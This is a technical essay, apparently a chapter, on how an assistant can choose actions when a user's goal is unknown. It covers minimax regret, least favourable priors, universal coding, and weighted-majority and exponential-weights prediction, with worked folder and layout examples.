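Minimax regret involves a prior, even though it is meant for people who don't have one. The minimax-Bayes approach describes a game between the assistant and an opponent, whom game theorists call nature. Nature chooses the prior, which is how often each goal comes up, to make the assistant's expected regret as large as possible. The assistant chooses its strategy at the same time, and neither sees the other's choice.

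With the two screen layouts, nature's best choice is to make a report 40% likely and slides 60% likely. Layout A then has an expected regret of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 minutes and layout B has 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so the program can't get below 2.4. The program's best choice is to use A 60% of the time and B 40%. Its expected regret is then 2.4 minutes for both a report and slides, so no other prior can raise it. The value of the game is therefore 2.4, and nature's 40–60 split is the least favourable prior.

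Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, show that such a game has a value whenever there are finitely many possible environments, states and actions and a fixed number of steps. Any randomized strategy is then equivalent to picking one of finitely many fixed strategies at random. Expected regret is an average over the assistant's choices and over nature's, which is the form that the standard minimax theorem of game theory requires (a theorem about codes identifies the least favourable prior in data compression). If π\* is the assistant's solution, β\* is nature's and L is expected regret, then

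L(π\*, β) ≤ L(π\*, β\*) for every prior β over the same set.

So the assistant's expected regret is never higher than the value of the game, whatever the true frequencies are.

If nature tried to minimize the assistant's reward, it could choose a situation in which nobody can earn any. A nature that maximizes regret gains nothing from that choice, because such a situation causes no regret. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider regret against a weaker benchmark, an assistant that knows the goal frequencies but not the goal. With this benchmark the game generally has no value, meaning that the result depends on who chooses first. An assistant that sees nature's prior before choosing can match the benchmark exactly, but one that has to choose first usually can't.

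A uniform prior need not be the least favourable one, although people often choose it to be safe. Under that prior, layout A has the lower expected regret, so the program would always use A and lose four minutes whenever the person prepared slides. Kleine Buening and colleagues found in their experiments that the least favourable prior depended on the problem, and that their minimax policies were more robust than policies based on a uniform prior.

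Knowing the least favourable prior is not enough either. Under the 40–60 split the two layouts are equally good, so a Bayesian with that prior might always choose A, with a regret of four minutes for slides. Mixing the layouts in the right proportions guarantees a lower maximum regret. A Bayesian can still regard the mixture as one of several optimal responses to that prior, but the prior is an odd one to hold, because it is chosen for being hard to cope with and may not describe anyone's habits.

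### Cooperating with unfamiliar partners

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, tested this idea on programs cooperating with unfamiliar partners. Here the unknown is the partner's behavior rather than a hidden goal. They compared three ways of training: treating all partners as equally likely, minimizing the largest regret, and maximizing the lowest score.

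Their first test was three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player scores 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player scores 5 and the other 0. The programs trained with nine kinds of partner, including ones that always cooperated, always defected or acted at random, and then played with 512 new partners that behaved similarly. The scores are totals over the three rounds.

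| Training method | Average, training partners | Lowest score | Largest regret | Average, new partners | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners equally likely | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Maximin | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |

With the training partners, minimax regret reduced the largest regret by about a quarter but lowered the average by 0.31 points. With new partners, it lowered the average by only 0.11 points. Maximin lowered the average with the training partners by more, 0.85 points, but had the best average with new partners.

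Maximin also had by far the largest regret. Its worst case was a partner who always defected, so it trained almost entirely with such partners and learned mostly to defect. Villin and colleagues found that it had not learned how to respond to a partner who cooperated. Two copies of a program that always defects would score 3 points each, compared with 12 if they cooperated, and that difference is the 9 points of regret in the table.

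The second test was a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver tomato soup in a small kitchen. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. Villin and colleagues trained two groups of ten partners, giving them different degrees of concern for the other player and different attitudes to risk. They used one group for training and kept the other for testing.

| Training method | Average, training partners | Lowest score | Average, new partners | Lowest score |
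|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners equally likely | 210 | 97 | 151 | 34 |
| Minimax regret | 232 | 144 | 172 | 65 |
| Maximin | 267 | 225 | 196 | 66 |

This time robustness seemed to require no trade-off, since both cautious methods had better averages as well as better worst cases. This is a little suspicious, because training with equally likely partners is meant to maximize the average score with those partners, and would have come first in the first column if training had fully succeeded. Villin and colleagues suggest that changing the mix of partners during training worked like a good curriculum and helped the programs learn faster. If so, the experiment is evidence for a training technique more than for minimax as a way of dealing with uncertainty. Each method also had only three training runs, and with new partners the gap in average score between minimax regret and equally likely partners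 is within the noise.

The maximin program did better than the minimax regret program in the kitchen, perhaps partly because regret is harder to measure. Calculating regret requires the best possible score with each partner. Villin and colleagues had to estimate these scores by training an additional program for every scenario, which takes a lot of computation and gives imprecise results.

The minimax guarantee covers only the partners in the training set. Villin and colleagues extend it to partners who behave similarly, but the extension is weak. For the Prisoner's Dilemma test, it allows the largest regret to rise by up to 22.5 points, even though the maximum score over three rounds is 15. They measured a rise of 0.56 points.

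### Goals too rare to affect the average

Training for the average can also leave out rare goals altogether. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. If it is elsewhere in only 1% of the mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the maximum average reward, so training that stops within 1% of the optimum may well produce such a mouse. That mouse will fail badly wherever cheese is usually somewhere else.

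Under minimax regret, an opponent would keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learned to follow it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy is within a small margin of the minimax optimum, its reward is within the same margin of the best possible reward for any mix of mazes. In their experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust than ordinary training but did not always find the minimax policy.

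The theorem assumes that the mouse can see the maze, but an assistant can't see the person's goal. Some regret is therefore unavoidable, such as the 2.4 minutes in the layout example. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a version of the result for hidden information, but it has to allow for this minimum regret. Minimax regret still makes the assistant pay attention to rare goals, but it can't guarantee near-perfect help with them.

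### Asking until the worst case is acceptable

An assistant can reduce its largest possible regret by asking questions before it acts. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier note that a person's preferences are often too complex for a program to ask about in full. Their program therefore keeps track of all the preferences that fit the answers so far and finds the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If that regret is acceptable, the program recommends the option. Otherwise it asks another question.

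Suppose a program is booking a train for a traveller, and the fast train saves an hour but costs $20 more. The program has only a range for what an hour is worth to the traveller, from $10 to $40. Booking the fast train could lose the traveller up to $10, and booking the slow one up to $20, so minimax regret favours the fast train. If a possible loss of $10 is too much, the program might ask whether an hour is worth more than $25. If the answer is yes, the fast train is better. If the answer is no, the slow train can lose the traveller at most $5, which may be acceptable. The program can make this choice without finding out exactly what the traveller's time is worth or assigning a probability to any of the possible values.

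*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies the same method to problems with many steps, in which the unknowns are the rewards for different states and actions. It finds that minimax regret is very effective at directing questions to the rewards that matter most for the decision. The calculations take a lot of computing time, but they save the person effort, which is usually scarcer. The paper also suggests learning from what people do, by treating their actions as limits on what their preferences could be. Fern and Tadepalli's consistent goal set works in much the same way, since each action rules out some goals, as an answer to a question would.

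### Chernoff's objection

The statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that adding an option nobody will choose can change which option minimax regret selects. Suppose the program gets a third layout, C, which saves one minute on a report and seven on slides.

| Layout | Saved on a report | Saved on slides | Regret for a report | Regret for slides | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
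| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Minimax regret picks A when the choice is between A and B, but picks B when C is added, although A and B save exactly as much time as before. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Chernoff considered the violation a "very serious" fault. Maximin does not have this fault and picks B in both cases. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that rules of the maximin kind can give options a fixed ranking, whereas a ranking by regret depends on what else is available.

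Randomizing removes this particular reversal. Using A one time in seven and C otherwise saves an average of two minutes on a report and six on slides, which is better than B, so a program that could randomize would drop B. But the problem comes back if C loses four minutes on a report instead of saving one. The program would then never use C, yet adding C to the list would still cut the share of A from 60% to 30%.

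*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one scenario can be made the minimax regret choice by adding a suitably designed option. A company that wanted its own layout to win could exploit this by trying to get such an option onto the list.

Defenders reply that an option like C is relevant because it shows that a layout can save seven minutes on slides, so choosing A now means giving up seven minutes instead of four. Minimax regret does ignore options that are never strictly the best for any goal, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses this weaker principle in its account of the rule. So adding an option that is worse than another in every case can't change the choice, as *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out. To change the choice, the company in the example would have to add a layout that was better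 than all the others for some task.

Manski argues that breaking the principle matters only if it makes people worse off. When minimax regret recommends a single option, no other option is at least as good in every case and better in some. Chernoff gave no argument beyond his feeling that a reasonable rule would not break the principle. Manski's reply seems strong enough to justify using minimax regret, but the worry about manipulation remains, because a choice can pass his test and still be the one the company wanted.

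The objection doesn't apply to the helper-action model, because a strategy's regret there is the number of mispredictions it makes, whatever other strategies are available. It does matter when the best possible result differs from goal to goal and depends on the list of options. In the train example, a new fare could change the recommendation even if the traveller would never buy that ticket.

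## Universal coding and the price of not knowing the prior

The earlier limits on mispredictions, log₂(1/q(g)) with a prior q and log₂ N without one, are also code lengths. Someone designing a code to compress data has a problem much like the assistant's, because they must decide which messages get short codewords before they know which will be common. Information theorists have worked out how much extra code length this ignorance causes. They have also shown that the minimax solution is Bayesian when the loss is code length.

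### Goals as messages

Suppose the student wants to record where each file went, using only 0s and 1s. They could write 0 for Homework, 10 for Slides, 110 for Letters and 111 for Photos. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where one ends. The lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Under the correct prior, each length equals log₂(1/q(g)) for its folder, and the average length is 1.75 bits, which is the entropy.

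Any prior gives a code in this way, and any such code gives a prior, since a codeword of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. The lengths need rounding if the probabilities aren't powers of two. But Bontemps (2008) notes in *Universal Coding on Infinite Alphabets* that arithmetic coding, which encodes a whole series of messages together, wastes at most two bits on the entire series. We can therefore call log₂(1/q(g)) the code length of goal g with little error.

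The myopic policy's mispredictions can't exceed the code length of the person's goal, by Fern and Tadepalli's halving argument, but there can be far fewer. With the correct prior, the student's average code length is 1.75 bits, and the assistant averages only 0.625 mispredictions. This is because the person's other actions also carry information about the goal, and an accepted offer doesn't count as a misprediction.

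If the assistant's prior q differs from the true frequencies p, the average code length exceeds the entropy by KL(p‖q), which is called the redundancy in coding theory. The photographer's prior has a redundancy of 0.875 bits when used for the student. A universal code has low redundancy for every source in some class. For an assistant, a source is a person with particular goal frequencies.

### The redundancy-capacity theorem

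Suppose the program runs on a shared computer and can't tell whether the student or the photographer is using it. The table gives the redundancy, in bits per file, of five priors the program could use. A mixture is a weighted average of the two people's frequencies.

| Prior | If the student is saving | If the photographer is saving |
|---|---|---|
| The student's frequencies | 0 | 0.875 |
| The photographer's frequencies | 0.875 | 0 |
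| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50–50 mixture | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 90–10 mixture in favour of the student | 0.010 | 0.675 |

The 50–50 mixture gives 5/16 each to Homework and Photos and 3/16 each to Slides and Letters. It is better than the uniform prior for both people, and no other prior has a lower maximum. The redundancy-capacity theorem explains why. For a class of sources P_θ,

min over q of [max over θ of KL(P_θ‖q)] = max over w of I(θ; X)

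The left side is the minimax redundancy, the smallest worst case that any single prior can achieve. On the right, w assigns a weight to each source, and the mutual information I(θ; X) is the average number of bits that an observation X gives about its source. Engineers call the maximum of this quantity the capacity of a channel, the most information that a noisy line can carry. In the example, the person is the input to the channel and the folder is the output. *Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998) credits Robert Gallager with the result, which several others then found independently.

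The proof has three steps:

1. Fix the weights w, and let M be the mixture of the sources with those weights. Haussler and Opper (1996), in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions*, show in a few lines that the average redundancy of any prior q is larger than that of M by exactly KL(M‖q), which is never negative. So M has the lowest average redundancy, and this average equals I(θ; X).
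2. The largest redundancy of any prior is at least as large as its average. It is therefore at least I(θ; X), whichever weights one uses to take the average.
3. Now choose the weights that make I(θ; X) as large as possible. If the redundancy for some source were above the average, moving a little weight to that source would raise I(θ; X) further, which is impossible. So the mixture's largest redundancy equals its average, and no prior can do better.

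The weights w are a prior over people instead of goals, and a Bayesian with that prior would use the mixture. So under log loss, where the assistant's loss is the code length of whatever goal comes up, the minimax strategy is Bayesian with the least favourable prior. The two screen layouts were tied under their least favourable prior, but such ties can't happen under log loss. KL(M‖q) is zero only if q is M, so a Bayesian with the least favourable prior has only one best choice, which is the minimax choice.

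The dispute is then partly about which prior to use. A Bayesian who thinks that nine users in ten are students would choose the last row of the table. If that is right, the average redundancy is 0.077 bits, compared with 0.204 for the 50–50 mixture. Someone who doesn't trust the nine-in-ten figure would choose the 50–50 mixture to avoid a redundancy of 0.675 bits whenever the photographer uses the computer. Both use a weighted average of the same two sets of frequencies, and a few weeks of counting who uses the computer could settle which weights are better.

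Merhav and Feder report that, under log loss and for long series, most sources in a class cause nearly as much excess loss as the worst one, if "most" is measured by the least favourable prior. Giving up protection against the worst source therefore gains little on typical ones. This weakens the common Bayesian complaint that minimax strategies prepare for cases that hardly ever arise.

But this is a special feature of log loss. Merhav and Feder give the example of someone who guesses a series of yes-or-no outcomes and is penalized only for wrong guesses. The best strategy is to guess whichever outcome is more common, so always guessing "yes" is optimal for half of all sources. An assistant's offers are more like guesses than like probabilities, so it can make no mispredictions with some people and many with others, even if their code lengths are similar.

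If the assistant knows only that the person has one of N goals, the class should include people who always have the same goal. Their goals identify them completely, so the capacity is log₂ N bits, and the least favourable prior weights them equally, which makes it uniform over the goals. With this prior, the assistant mispredicts at most log₂ N times. The uniform prior minimises the worst-case code length, but not always the worst-case number of mispredictions. For 16 goals along a corridor, the code length is four bits, but an assistant that always offers to carry on mispredicts at most once.

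### Shtarkov's code

Redundancy is an average over the goals a person might have. A guarantee can also cover every possible series of goals, however unlikely. The usual measure is then regret, which here means the extra code length compared with the candidate prior that, in hindsight, gives the series its shortest code.

Yuri Shtarkov found the minimax strategy in 1987. For each series x, take the highest probability that any candidate gives it, then divide by the total of these maxima so that the results add up to one:

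p\*(x) = max over θ of P_θ(x) / Σ_y [max over θ of P_θ(y)]

For a single file saved by the student or the photographer, the maxima are 1/2 for Homework, 1/4 for Slides, 1/4 for Letters and 1/2 for Photos. Dividing each by their sum, 1.5, gives Shtarkov's probabilities of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The regret is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits, for every folder. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2001) point out in *Worst-Case Bounds for the Logarithmic Loss of Predictors* that this strategy is the only minimax one because its regret is the same in every case. Any other set of probabilities must give less to at least one series, which raises the regret for that series.

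The 50–50 mixture has a regret of 0.678 bits for Homework and Photos and 0.415 for the other two, so its worst case is slightly worse than that of Shtarkov's code. No weighting of the two people can match Shtarkov's probabilities, because every mixture gives Homework and Photos a combined 5/8, while Shtarkov's code gives them 2/3. The minimax strategy for individual series, unlike the one for average redundancy, is therefore not always a Bayesian mixture of the candidates.

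Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that a mixture's worst-case regret can be many times that of Shtarkov's code. Their example has two candidates for a series of n yes-or-no outcomes. One gives "yes" a probability of 1/2 each time, and the other gives it 1/2 + 1/(2n). With 1,000 outcomes, the second probability is 0.5005, almost the same as the first. But if all 1,000 outcomes are "no", the first candidate gives the series about 2.7 times the probability that the second does. An equal mixture then has a regret of about 0.55 bits, while Shtarkov's code has a regret of only about 0.02 bits for every series. Shifting the weights hardly helps, because it makes the mixture worse for a series of 1,000 "yes" outcomes. The ratio of the mixture's worst-case regret to that of Shtarkov's code grows at least in proportion to √n.

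In absolute terms, though, half a bit across 1,000 outcomes is very little. An equal mixture of N candidates never has a regret above log₂ N bits, which is one bit here. Mixtures are also much easier to use. Shtarkov's code requires knowing the length of the series in advance and summing over every series that could occur, whereas a mixture can update after each outcome. In one of their proofs, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi combine the two by sorting similar candidates into groups, using Shtarkov's code within each group, and taking an equal mixture of the groups.

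### Learning the prior from finished tasks

An assistant that sees where each file ends up can learn the goal prior by counting, as in the earlier photographer example. The question is how much it loses by not starting with the right prior.

A standard method is the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate, which adds one half to every count. With k possible goals, if goal j has come up n_j times in the first i tasks, its probability for the next task is

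(n_j + ½) / (i + k/2)

The initial prior gives each of the student's four folders a probability of 1/4. If the first file goes to Homework, the probability of Homework rises to 1.5/3, or one half, and the probability of each other folder falls to 1/6.

Bontemps quotes a bound by Olivier Catoni on the cost of this method. For every series of n goals, the total code length exceeds that of the best fixed prior in hindsight by at most

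(k − 1)/2 × log₂ n + log₂ k bits.

With 16 goals and 1,000 tasks, this is 7.5 × 9.97 + 4, or about 79 bits, which is 0.08 bits per task. The total grows slowly, so the cost per task soon becomes negligible:

| Tasks | Largest total excess (bits) | Per task |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 79 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 104 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 129 | 0.001 |

The first term comes from having to describe the unknown frequencies. There are 15 unknown numbers, since the sixteen frequencies add up to one. After n tasks, the data determine each of them only to within about 1/√n, and writing down a number to that precision takes about log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits. *Universal Lossless Compression with Unknown Alphabets* cites a matching lower bound of about this many bits per unknown probability when the series is long.

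The bound of 79 bits is somewhat loose. A sharper formula in *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* (Boucheron, Garivier and Gassiat, 2008) puts the worst case for the same 16 goals and 1,000 tasks at about 63 extra bits, and Shtarkov's code would add about 57. Adding one to each count instead of one half, as Laplace did, can add 109 bits if every file goes to the same folder. *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008) likewise finds that the guaranteed error of Krichevsky's method is half that of Laplace's. But if the person uses all 16 folders equally, Laplace's method adds less, about 47 bits compared with 56. Each method is a Bayesian mixture with its own prior over possible frequencies. Laplace's prior treats all sets of frequencies as equally likely, while the prior for adding one half gives more weight to people who use a few folders heavily.

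### From bits to mispredictions

Combining Catoni's bound with Fern and Tadepalli's limit for a single goal gives a bound on mispredictions over many tasks. This combined result, given below, appears in neither source. Suppose the assistant starts each task with the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate as its goal prior and then follows the myopic policy, and that the person behaves according to the helper-action model. Let q_t be the prior at the start of task t and g_t the goal of that task.

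1. In task t, the assistant makes at most log₂(1/q_t(g_t)) mispredictions.
2. Over n tasks, it therefore makes at most the sum of these terms, which is the code length of the whole series.
3. The best fixed prior in hindsight matches the observed frequencies of the goals, and its code length is n × Ĥ, where Ĥ is the entropy of those frequencies. By Catoni's bound,

total mispredictions ≤ n × Ĥ + (k − 1)/2 × log₂ n + log₂ k.

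If someone's 1,000 files are spread over 16 folders with an entropy of 3 bits, the assistant averages at most 3.08 mispredictions per file. If it had started with the correct frequencies, the limit would have been 3. The bound holds for any sequence of goals, even one chosen by an opponent.

The guarantee compares the number of mispredictions with the code length of the best fixed prior, which may be much higher than the number of mispredictions that prior would have led to. It is also weak for someone who saves 500 files to one folder and the next 500 to another. Under the best fixed prior for the whole series, the code length is still one bit per file, although an assistant that noticed the change would make hardly any mispredictions.

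### When counting is slow

The number of extra bits needed to learn the prior depends heavily on the number of goals. With the 226 folders of the earlier experiment, the bound for 1,000 tasks is about 1.1 bits per task instead of 0.08. If goals far outnumber tasks, counting hardly helps. *Generalized Independent Components Analysis Over Finite Alphabets* (2018) approximates the worst-case number of extra bits per task in this case as log₂(m/n), for m goals and n tasks. With a million goals and 1,000 tasks, that is 10 bits per task. If every task has a different goal, the entropy of the observed frequencies adds another 10 bits, for a total of 20. A uniform prior over a million goals needs the same number, so the assistant has learned nothing useful. An assistant for building houses therefore has to learn what houses have in common instead of counting how often each one comes up.

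Dividing tasks into contexts also slows learning. Someone may use different folders on weekdays and at weekends, or for different projects. In *Redundancy Capacity Theorem for On-Line Learning*, Shayovitz and Feder study prediction when a visible feature, such as the weather on the day of a horse race, may change how often each outcome occurs. They prove that the minimax predictor keeps a separate record for each value of the feature and never pools them, even though the frequencies might turn out to be identical. The least favourable prior makes the contexts independent, so observations from one don't help predict outcomes in another.

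With 16 folders and ten contexts of 100 files each, counting each context separately raises the bound from 79 bits to 538. A Bayesian who expects people to behave similarly across contexts would pool some of the data and usually learn faster. The minimax doctor in the previous section had the same difficulty with patients of different ages.

All of these results also depend on the assistant finding out what the goal was. In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the assistant never finds out and sees only the person's action and the reward that follows. The person and the assistant both run learning algorithms, and their regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if they agree beforehand on how to translate sequences of human actions into assistant policies. Going from 1,000 rounds to 100,000 multiplies √T by ten but raises the 79 bits only to 129.

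The benchmark is also lower, at 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have received. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can do well against a higher fraction unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. The slower rate is due partly to hidden goals and partly to the two sides having to work out what the person's actions should mean. But the comparison suggests that showing the assistant where each file ended up helps a great deal.

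### Priors over infinitely many goals

Some lists of goals, such as all the documents a person might write, never end. A uniform prior over such a list is impossible because the probabilities must add up to one. If every goal has the same positive probability, the total is infinite, and if every goal has probability zero, the total is zero.

No other prior is safe for everyone either. The probabilities in any prior q over an endless list of goals must eventually become tiny, so we can pick a first goal with probability at most 2⁻², a second with at most 2⁻⁴, a third with at most 2⁻⁸, and so on, doubling the exponent each time. Suppose a person has the first of these goals half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. The entropy of this person's goals is only 2 bits, but their average code length under q is infinite, because each goal contributes at least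 one bit to it (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8, and so on).

Boucheron and colleagues cite John Kieffer's general result that a class of sources has a universal code, even in a weak sense, only if a single prior has a finite KL divergence from every source in the class. The class of all possible frequencies on an endless list does not meet this condition. An assistant can still have a finite limit for each goal, since log₂(1/q(g)) is finite whenever q(g) is positive, but no single limit covers all goals.

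Peter Elias's codes for the whole numbers show how to give every goal a positive probability at a moderate price. Number the goals 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write the number of the goal in binary. The reader needs to know where the number ends, so the code first gives its length, and before that the length of the length. In the version that Bontemps uses, goal 1 takes one bit, and any later goal x takes

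1 + ⌊log₂ x⌋ + 2 × ⌊log₂(⌊log₂ x⌋ + 1)⌋ bits,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Goal 226 takes 14 bits and goal 1,000,000 takes 28, compared with about 8 and 20 under uniform priors over lists of those lengths. The extra bits are the price of not having to say where the list stops. Jorma Rissanen's universal prior for the integers, from 1983, continues the idea by encoding the length of the length of the length, for as many steps as the number requires.

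Bontemps combines Elias's code with counting. His method uses the add-one-half rule for numbers up to the largest seen so far. It marks any larger number with an extra symbol, then writes that number out in Elias's code. If the probability of goal x falls off exponentially as x increases, the redundancy grows only as the square of log n, and no code can do substantially better. Boucheron and colleagues show that the redundancy is much higher if the probability falls off more slowly, as a power of x. For example, if the probabilities may be as large as a constant divided by x², the redundancy grows at least as fast as √n.

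These guarantees all depend on the likely goals coming early in the list, so the order of the list acts as a prior. Elias's code gives goal 1 a probability of 1/2 and goal 1,000 a probability of 1 in 65,536. Listing folders by how recently the person used them favours current habits. Alphabetical order is a much less reasonable basis for a prior, since it would make a student's Assignments folder more probable than Thesis because of its name.

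Ray Solomonoff proposed a less arbitrary order in the 1960s. Each hypothesis gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it, so simpler hypotheses are more probable. These lengths depend on the programming language, but a program in one language will run in another with a translator in front of it. Switching languages therefore changes each length by at most the length of a translator, however complicated the hypothesis.

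A 500-bit translator is negligible when compressing a large library, but it could raise an assistant's limit on mispredictions by 500, which is more than the number of offers in most tasks. Finding the shortest program is also uncomputable in general, so a practical assistant has to use a restricted language, and the choice of language matters. In a language with commands for walls, floors and roofs, an ordinary Minecraft house has a short description and a random heap of blocks has a long one. A language that names the block in each cell gives every house a description of the same length, which amounts to a uniform prior over houses.

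## Expert advice when people err, change their minds or return

The limits on mispredictions given so far assume that people never act against their own goal and never change it partway through a task. But people sometimes click on the wrong folder or change their minds. Prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning, has methods that still work when they do.

In prediction with expert advice, an expert is any source of predictions, good or bad. An assistant can treat each possible goal as an expert. The expert for Homework, for example, always predicts that the student will do whatever leads to Homework. The assistant looks at all the experts' predictions, makes its own offer, and then sees what the student does. It aims to be wrong only slightly more often than the best expert, without knowing in advance which expert that is.

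### One slip rules out the true goal

The standard way to count errors in this setting goes back to Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988). A learner answers a series of yes-or-no questions and is told the right answer after each one. The right answers follow some rule from a known list, and the learner tries to make few mistakes whatever the questions are. The halving algorithm takes a majority vote among the rules that have been right every time. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules, so the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes with N rules.

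Fern and colleagues point out that an offer of help is a prediction of the person's next action, so their problem is closely related to Littlestone's. If there are only two possible actions and each goal calls for one of them, the myopic policy with a uniform prior is the halving algorithm. Their model also allows more than two actions, and its situations come from the person's own moves instead of an arbitrary list of questions.

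The halving algorithm fails if the true rule is ever wrong. When the student clicks on Personal by mistake on the way to Homework, as in the earlier example, the myopic policy rules out Homework and then offers Letters. The student goes back up instead, which is inconsistent with both Letters and Photos, the only goals left. The consistent goal set is then empty, so the assistant has no basis for its next offer.

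### Weighted Majority

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) solves this problem by lowering an expert's weight when it is wrong instead of removing it. The assistant gives each expert a starting weight and offers the action whose supporters have the greatest total weight. After a misprediction, it multiplies each wrong expert's weight by a number β, where 0 ≤ β < 1. With equal starting weights and β = 0, this is the halving algorithm.

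With β = ½ and the correct prior as the starting weights, the same misclick leads to only one misprediction. The assistant first offers Courses, but the student clicks on Personal. Homework's weight drops from 1/2 to 1/4 and Slides' from 1/4 to 1/8, while Letters and Photos stay at 1/8 each. The Homework and Slides experts now both predict that the student will go back up. Their combined weight is 3/8, so the assistant offers to go back up. It then offers Courses and Homework, and all three offers are right.

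The general limit comes from tracking the total weight. Suppose N experts each start with weight 1, the assistant mispredicts M times, and some expert is wrong m times.

1. When the assistant mispredicts, the action the person took had at most half the weight behind it, because the assistant chose an action with at least as much. So the experts that were wrong held at least half the weight. Multiplying their weights by β leaves at most (1 + β)/2 of the total.
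2. After M mispredictions, the total weight is therefore at most N × ((1 + β)/2)^M.
3. The expert that was wrong m times still has a weight of at least β^m, and the total can't be smaller than that.

Putting the last two steps together and taking logarithms gives

M ≤ [log₂ N + m × log₂(1/β)] / log₂(2/(1 + β)).

With 16 goals, three slips and β = ½, the limit is (4 + 3)/0.415 = 16.9, so the assistant makes at most 16 mispredictions. An omniscient assistant, which knows the goal but cannot predict slips, would make three. The limit holds regardless of when the slips occur. It also holds for people with several good options if the assistant lowers the weight of every goal that the person's choice contradicts. Those goals always hold at least half the weight, by the halving argument for the myopic policy.

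The best value of β depends on how often the person slips. The table gives the largest possible number of mispredictions with 16 goals.

| Slips | β = 0 | β = ¼ | β = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 | no limit | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | no limit | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | no limit | 35 | 33 |

If the starting weights are a goal prior q, log₂(1/q(g)) replaces log₂ N in the limit on mispredictions. With β = ½ and one slip, the correct prior for the student gives a limit of four mispredictions for Homework and nine for Photos. A uniform prior gives a limit of seven for every folder.

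The limit is also lower when several goals fit the person's behaviour about equally well. If four of the 16 goals each fit with at most three exceptions, the limit for β = ½ falls from 16 to 12. Folders in the same part of the tree often fit about equally well, because the clicks that lead to them are the same until near the end.

Littlestone and Warmuth also give a version for infinite lists of goals. If goal number i starts with a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), the weights add up to one, and the limit on mispredictions grows only with the logarithm of i. For goal number 100, with three slips and β = ½, the limit is 41. The program starts with only the first few goals and adds more as its mispredictions increase.

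### Exponential weights

Weighted Majority's guarantee is weaker when slips are common. With β = ½, each slip adds about 2.4 to the limit on the assistant's mistakes, and no value of β brings this below two. Any assistant that doesn't randomize has the same problem. Suppose two experts always disagree, and an opponent makes the assistant wrong every time. One of the experts is right at least half the time, so the assistant makes at least twice as many mistakes as that expert.

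An assistant can avoid this by choosing an expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and following its prediction. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (1998), in *On Prediction of Individual Sequences*, give a short proof for a method of this kind, usually called exponential weights. An expert's loss L is the number of times it has been wrong, and its weight is

w = e^(−ηL),

where the learning rate η controls how quickly the weights change. After n steps, the assistant's expected number of mispredictions exceeds that of the best expert by at most

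√((n/2) × ln N).

The proof again follows the total weight. It starts at N and ends no lower than the weight of the best expert, e^(−ηL\*), where L\* is that expert's loss. Its logarithm therefore falls by at most ln N + ηL\*. But Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, shows that the logarithm falls in each step by at least η times the assistant's chance of being wrong, minus η²/8. Adding up the steps and rearranging gives

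expected mispredictions ≤ L\* + (ln N)/η + ηn/8.

Changing the learning rate η lowers one of the last two terms and raises the other, because the assistant is slow to find a good expert when η is low and overreacts when it is high. The two terms are equal when η = √(8 ln N/n), which gives the square-root bound.

With 16 goals and 1,000 steps, the assistant makes on average at most 37 more mispredictions than the best expert. If the best expert is wrong 100 times, the assistant's average is at most 137, while the bound for Weighted Majority with β = ½ is 250. Over 100,000 steps, the assistant averages at most 372 extra mispredictions, under 0.4% of the steps. In general no method can do much better, because the bound is nearly exact for some large sets of experts and long series.

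Here too, the prior sets the starting weights, and ln(1/q(g)) replaces ln N. Over 1,000 steps, with the learning rate tuned for 16 equally likely goals, the limit on extra mispredictions is 23 if the prior gives the best expert a probability of 1/2, and 65 if that probability is 1/1,000. The second prior is bad, but 65 extra mispredictions in 1,000 steps is still tolerable.

### The same weights as Bayes' rule

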